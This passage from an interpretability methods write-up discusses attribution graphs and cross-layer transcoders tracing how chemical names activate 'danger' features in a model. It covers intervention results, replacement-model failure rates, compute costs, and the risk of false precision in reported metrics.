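| Chemical names, with danger features held fixed | 0 | −0.1 | not measured |

All the predicted effects have the right sign. The graph is accurate about the question features but greatly underestimates the effects of the other two groups. The last row supports the claim that the chemical names act through the danger features, since removing the names has little effect when the danger features can't respond. The evidence therefore supports the broad order of events in the researchers' explanation, but it doesn't show how the chemical names activate the danger features, because most of that step lies in the errors.

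The researchers also test 60 questions about household chemicals, and the replacement model gives a different first word on nine of them. Pooling these with the 300 conversations would give 97.5% agreement. The separate failure rates are below about 1% for ordinary conversations and 15% (95% confidence interval roughly 8% to 26%) for the questions that matter here.

### Cost and false precision

A full report takes little extra computation, because most of the computation happens earlier, when researchers train the transcoders. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight high-end GPUs to train a CLT for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but Hanna and colleagues can make graphs and run interventions for Gemma-2-2B on a single free cloud GPU with 15 GB of memory. The uncorrected output takes one more run of the model, and the pathway shares take only some arithmetic on a matrix the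 researchers already have.

Long prompts are harder because they have more active features, and the matrix grows with the square of the number of features. By default, *circuit-tracer* includes at most 7,500 features, which allows about 56 million connections. A report on a long prompt should include whether the graph reached this limit.

Repeating the whole process can also take a lot of compute. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours to extract their circuits, which limited how many repetitions they could run. For attribution graphs, human time may be a bigger constraint than compute, since people still label and group most features by hand. It would be reasonable to publish only the output match and graph scores for exploratory work, and to require the full report when someone relies on an explanation to argue that a model is safe.

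A more serious objection is that so many numbers could make an uncertain explanation look exact. A traced share of 20% depends on the choice of dictionary, the use of absolute values and how researchers grouped the features. It also does not show whether "danger" is the right label. Researchers can reduce this problem by rounding the figures and giving the range across reasonable settings, as with the 0% and 20% in the example.

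A report should not combine the measures into a single grade. A weighted average would let the well-explained question features make up for the poorly explained danger features. A single grade would also encourage researchers to optimise for it, and even the individual scores may be poor targets. When Draye and colleagues tried to train CLTs directly for a high replacement score, the results were unstable and noisy.
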